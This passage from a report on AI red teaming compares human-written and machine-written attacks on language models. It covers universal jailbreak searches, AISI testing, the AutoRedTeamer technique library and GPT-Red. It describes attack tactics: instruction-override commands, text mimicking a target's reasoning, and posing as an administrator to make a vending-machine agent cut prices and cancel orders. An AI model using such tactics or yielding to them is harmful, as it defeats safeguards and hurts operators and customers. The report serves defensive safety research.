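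OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip. The best one it found hardly reduced Sol's ability on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the filters recording but not blocking, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under this attack and 83.6% without it. With the filters blocking, Sol at first completed 10.0% under the attack, and none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

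The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for over a month, using human and automated methods, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they reported.

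Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately whether a message had triggered a filter. An outsider would probably need much longer to succeed. OpenAI doesn't say in what order the tests were run, so some of the institute's successes may have come before the safeguards were strengthened. Even so, these successes are a reason to doubt that reducing the success rate of one machine-found attack to 0% protects against attacks that skilled people would find. They are weaker evidence about crowdworkers, who have neither the skill nor the access.

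### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would start with three identical copies of one assistant. Researchers would train one copy on attacks written by people and another on machine-written attacks, and give the third neither kind of training. Both training sets would cover the same list of harms, contain the same number of attacks and take their safe replies from the same source. New human attackers would then try to get harmful replies from all three copies.

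The training sets would also have to be comparable in difficulty. If the human attacks had all succeeded against an unprotected assistant and the machine-written ones came from an intensive search against a strong one, any difference in results could be due to how the attacks were selected. Researchers could avoid this by collecting both sets against the same starting model, with the same number of turns and the same judge.

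Each copy should refuse the same share of harmless requests, because otherwise the strictest one may look safest simply because it refuses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* matches filters this way in most of its comparisons, adjusting each filter's threshold until it blocks 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. An assistant's refusal rate can't be adjusted as simply, but researchers could train copies with different numbers of harmless examples and compare those that refuse harmless requests at similar rates.

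The new attackers should not include anyone who wrote training attacks, since a copy might have learned that person's habits. They should receive a copy at random, without knowing which one, and have the same time, pay and number of turns whichever copy they get. They also need to attack each copy live, because collecting attacks against only one copy and replaying them on the others would make that copy look worse than it was, as happened with the repaired classifiers of Dinan and colleagues. A new attacker model should also test all the copies, to show whether training on human-written attacks protects against machine-written ones.

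Training on equal numbers of attacks would show whether human or machine-written attacks are better examples, but a developer with a fixed budget would want to know which protects better for the same money. At the earlier estimates of $8 to $10 for each confirmed crowdworker success, $10,000 buys 1,000 to 1,250 attacks. At $0.37 to $1.40 for each distinct machine-written success, it buys about 7,100 to 27,000, excluding fixed costs. Even if each human attack is a better example, the larger machine-written set could give more protection. The experiment therefore needs another copy of the assistant, trained on as many machine-written attacks as the human budget would buy.

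The experiment would not have to be very large if the copies differed noticeably. Researchers would need about 680 conversations per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15% at the usual standard of significance. That would cost less than $1,200 per copy with crowdworkers at $1.70 per conversation, or about $34,000 with experts at $50 per half-hour conversation. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1% would take about 4,700 conversations per copy, which would cost about $8,000 with crowdworkers or $235,000 with experts. The true requirement would be higher in every case because conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other.

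It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole experiment, but some studies have run parts of it. Yun and colleagues trained copies of a target on different sets of attacks and tested each copy on the other's set, but all the attacks came from language models. The *IH-Challenge* study had remote workers attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the model was trained to resist such attacks. That comparison can show whether training helps against people, but not whether machine-written or human-written attacks are better to train on.

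*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) comes closer in one respect, although its models judged whether one statement follows from another instead of holding a dialogue. The data came from ANLI, a benchmark built over several rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a model. The researchers trained a generator to imitate the human examples from the first round, had it produce 10,000 new ones, and trained a model on those. They then tested the model on examples people wrote in later rounds.

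Training on the imitations made the model more resistant to human examples from later rounds, even when the generator had learned from only about 1,000 of the 16,900 human examples available. With fewer than 500, the model was no more resistant in later rounds. More human examples led to better protection, but the model's accuracy on the first round was lower unless the generator had at least 8,000 of them. If dialogue attacks work the same way, a developer could pay people to write about a thousand attacks and use a language model to generate more. But a person attacking an assistant can choose the subject, change tactics and continue for many turns, while the ANLI task allows only a short piece of text with a known correct answer.

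## How are people and models combined?

Combinations of people and attacker models differ in whether people or models devise the attacks, vary them and judge the results. To show that a combination beats either source alone, a study needs to compare attacks by people, by a model, and by both together, on similar budgets. Only a few studies come close to making this comparison.

### People write seeds and a model multiplies them

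The simplest way to combine people and models is to give a language model some attacks written by people and ask it for more. Anthropic did this in 2022 for a training method called Constitutional AI, which used both human-written and machine-written attack prompts.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi et al., 2025) measured the effect of multiplying seeds, but on image generators, so the results may not carry over to dialogue assistants. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public competition in which people wrote innocent-looking requests that produced unsafe images. They read the competitors' explanations of their attacks and identified seven strategies, such as vague wording or a change of country.

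Four language models then wrote five variants each for every combination of seed and strategy. Software kept the four variants that differed most from one another, which gave 28 new prompts per seed and 27,650 in total, after some refusals. For comparison, the researchers also had the models work from a seed without a strategy, and from a strategy without a seed. Three classifiers checked the resulting images:

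| Source of the prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Models with a human seed | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Models with a human strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Models with both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

The full combination had the highest rate on one classifier, Stable Diffusion's filter, and the lowest on the other two. Even that highest rate is doubtful, because many of the filter's flags were probably wrong. The filter checks for 17 sexual concepts, yet it flagged 40.7% of the images that came from seeds about bias and 39.6% of those from sexual seeds. Human prompts were the most effective as measured by Q16, which also checks for violence and hate.

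The human prompts had an advantage, however. They were scored on images that competitors had chosen to submit, presumably because the images were unsafe, while the new prompts were scored on whatever the image generators produced.

The combination did better on variety. Its prompts named 535 different places, compared with 58 in the human prompts, but the combined set was almost 28 times as large. The models that had only a seed are a fairer comparison, and they named 186 places in 1,000 prompts. So models seem to add this kind of variety even when the sets are the same size. However, one of the seven strategies was an instruction to change the place, so some of the gain in the full set came directly from that instruction.

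In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three collections of prompts and report that it increased geographic and demographic coverage about twentyfold on average. They conclude that developers should amplify human attackers instead of replacing them. Neither version really tests replacement, because every group of machine-written prompts in the 2025 experiment started from a human seed or strategy.

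### People choose from what a model suggests

People can also filter attacks after a model has written them. Purpura and colleagues describe AART, a 2023 system by Radharapu and colleagues in which a language model generates attacks and people select the relevant ones or discard those unlikely to succeed. This takes much less effort than writing attacks, but people may discard some that would have surprised them by succeeding.

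Other tools suggest attacks while a person works. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), six employees of a technology company used one such tool, AdaTest++, to look for failures. For one task, GPT-3 both suggested the questions and powered the chatbot that answered them. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professional red teamers rewrote prompts by hand, then with two kinds of automated help, one of which rewrites a prompt from the point of view of an imagined person. Groups this small can show how people use a tool but reveal little about its effect on their success.

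*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that does measure success. The researchers asked 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, to attack a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a model's help, and about half had the help first. With help, the student named the kinds of failure to look for, and the model suggested three messages and explained each one. Students could send a suggestion, edit it or write their own message.

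With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% of messages to 14.2%. In total, 11 of 248 messages succeeded without help and 51 of 310 succeeded with help. Students spent about 14 hours in each condition, so each success took roughly 77 minutes without help and 17 minutes with help. The benefit was uneven, since 35 of the 71 students had no success in either session.

Students who were given suggestions also tried more tactics, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. As a group, though, the students had already covered every tactic and every kind of failure on the researchers' lists without help, so the suggestions didn't lead them to any new category.

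The messages that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9%) than in the unassisted one (4.4%). Students may have picked up ideas from the suggestions, or those who preferred to write their own messages may have been better attackers to begin with. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that their own messages had begun to follow the same style.

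The experiment doesn't show how much the people contributed, because the model never attacked alone. Nearly half of the students sent only generated messages. Those messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the students' own messages, but the difference could be due to chance. Software that sent the suggestions automatically might have done as well for less money.

### When review becomes approval

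Park and colleagues deliberately left the final judgement to people. A second model read each finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted a report. The student then had to confirm or correct the flags and the report.

In practice, the students corrected very little. The second model flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted messages, although only 51 counted as successful attacks, so it either raised many false alarms or applied a much looser standard. Yet the students chose the same category of failure as the model for 96% of the flagged messages. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said they felt more connected to the reports they wrote themselves and spent little time thinking about the drafted ones.

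The participants were students in a timed class exercise, and professionals might check more carefully. But a developer who counts such reports as human-verified could be counting the model's verdict twice. Asking people to record their own verdict before they see the model's would be a simple safeguard.

### A model searches around what people found

Models can also add to the prompts people have already found. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) describes Amplio, a tool that helps people extend an existing collection of prompts. Park and colleagues say it is meant to find and fill the parts of a dataset that have few examples. The user decides which gaps matter, and a model writes the new prompts. In the user study, experienced red teamers started from 1,000 prompts sampled from one of Anthropic's datasets and tried three methods of adding to them.

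A specially trained attacker model can do something similar. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, is easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance on tactics. A developer can therefore give it an attack that people have discovered and have it look for variations. Anthropic made some of the attacks used to train its filters in a similar way.

Having a person find an attack and a model search for variations on it is particularly useful for defence. A developer who fixes only the wording the person found leaves the assistant open to similar attacks, which a model can find faster than a person can. The model's search is less likely to find weaknesses unrelated to the original attack.

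### Human-made and agent-made attack libraries

AutoRedTeamer goes further by also automating the search for techniques that people have discovered. In Zhou and colleagues' system, one agent searches an academic database for recent papers on attacking language models and scores them for novelty and reported success. It then writes code for the promising techniques, some of which combine ideas from several papers. A technique enters the system's library if it succeeds on at least 30% of a small set of test goals. During an attack, another agent chooses techniques from the library and records which combinations have worked.

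The library began with four techniques that Zhou and colleagues call human-based, and the agent added eight. They compared three versions against a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters:

| Attack library | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Human-based techniques only | 75% |
| Agent-proposed techniques only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

One sentence in the paper gives 86% for the full library. The table, the main results and the text that discusses them all give 82%, so 86% is probably a mistake.

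If the comparison used the same 240 goals as the main experiment, the version with the human-based library achieved about 180 of them, the version with the agent-proposed library about 187, and the version with both about 197. The difference of seven between the first two could easily be chance. The gain of 17 from adding the agent's techniques to the human ones is at the edge of what chance could produce. Some of that gain may also come from having more techniques to choose from, since the full library offered twelve instead of four.

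The labels also don't cleanly separate human work from model work. One of the four "human-based" techniques is PAIR, in which a language model writes the attacks. Several of the agent's techniques came from papers by human researchers, while others were new, including some based on logic puzzles. No person carried out the attacks in any version. The experiment suggests that published techniques collected and applied by software work about as well as a short list chosen by experts, which is useful to a developer who can't keep up with the research. It provides little evidence about whether software can replace the people who invent the techniques.

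### What laboratories still give to people

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used manual, automated and mixed methods of red teaming. It distinguishes issues, such as hate speech, from examples of an issue and from the attacks that elicit those examples. It expects people to help with all three, and automation mainly to produce more examples and attacks. After a human campaign, staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, then turn the useful findings into automated tests for later models. OpenAI used this process to prepare its o1 models for release.

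One reason to keep people in red teaming is that they can notice problems nobody had asked about. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o's speech feature, which red teamers found would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked to. An attacker model rewarded for eliciting hate speech would get no reward for finding this. Once people have identified the problem, a developer can build a detector for it and test for it automatically.

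By July 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to produce many of its training attacks, because human exercises took too long to design and run. The company says in its announcement of GPT-Red that it will also continue to use human and third-party red teaming.

Anthropic divided the work on its filters in much the same way. Models wrote most of the training material, and the company then paid people to attack the filters. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Anthropic has described red teaming as qualitative work that can prepare the way for automated measurement. On this view, people find out what software should measure. In the bounty programmes, people also test afterwards whether the measurements missed anything.

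Google's position is harder to establish from its research. *From Seed to Harvest*, which several Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote, favours building on human attacks. But research papers don't show how the company divides red teaming between people and models before it releases a Gemini model.

Smaller teams may rely more on people. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, found limited use of automated red-teaming tools. One interviewee thought that detecting harmful content often requires human thinking because machines lack the emotional capacity to understand it. Another described a small red team that used generative AI to do more with few people, and eventually took over leading exercises from the company's defenders.

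OpenAI expects that, as models become more capable, people will need more specialised knowledge to tell whether an answer is harmful. That would shift work from crowdworkers to experts, even if the total amount of human work stayed the same.

### Where will new attacks come from?

Researchers disagree about whether people will remain the main source of new attacks. Those who think so can point to how much automated attackers borrow from people. AutoRedTeamer's agent reads papers by human researchers, and Quaye and colleagues developed their image prompts from human seeds and strategies. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* found that automation outperformed manual work on most Crucible puzzles, but that manual work sometimes did better on those that needed a creative approach.

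A single prompt written by a person can also outperform automated search. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one fixed prompt by an expert known as Pliny achieved 14% of the goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while four automated methods that revise or search for attacks achieved between 0% and 5%. AutoRedTeamer, whose library included Pliny's prompt, achieved 28%. Against GPT-4o, however, three of those four automated methods beat Pliny's prompt.

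The case for trained attackers rests mainly on OpenAI's work. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to write text that resembles the target's own reasoning, which the target treats as its own. They say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though another research group discovered it at about the same time. GPT-Red may therefore have found the attack before its developers did, but people were also able to find it. GPT-Red also started from GPT-5.5, which may have learned about many published attacks in training.

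An early version of GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the target. The researchers trained it against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that it had found weaknesses particular to each model instead of relying on the same attack for all of them.

OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the 2025 prompt-injection competition against GPT-5.6. None worked; the one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red, the trained attacker, still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts in the same kind of scenario. This is evidence that it can find attacks beyond those people had already recorded. But GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6, while the human attacks were replayed unchanged.

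In a test on a real system, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. People chose the target, set three goals and supplied a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then used an old tactic, posing as a trusted administrator, and achieved all three goals. It got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, to order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

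Much of the disagreement comes from using "new attack" to mean different things. GPT-Red can find a new way to achieve a goal someone has given it. The voice imitation in GPT-4o was a new kind of failure that nobody had set as a goal.

If developers logged when each kind of attack was first found, and whether a person or a model found it, they could see how often people find new kinds after a model trained to attack has finished its search, and how often such a model finds new kinds after people have finished theirs.
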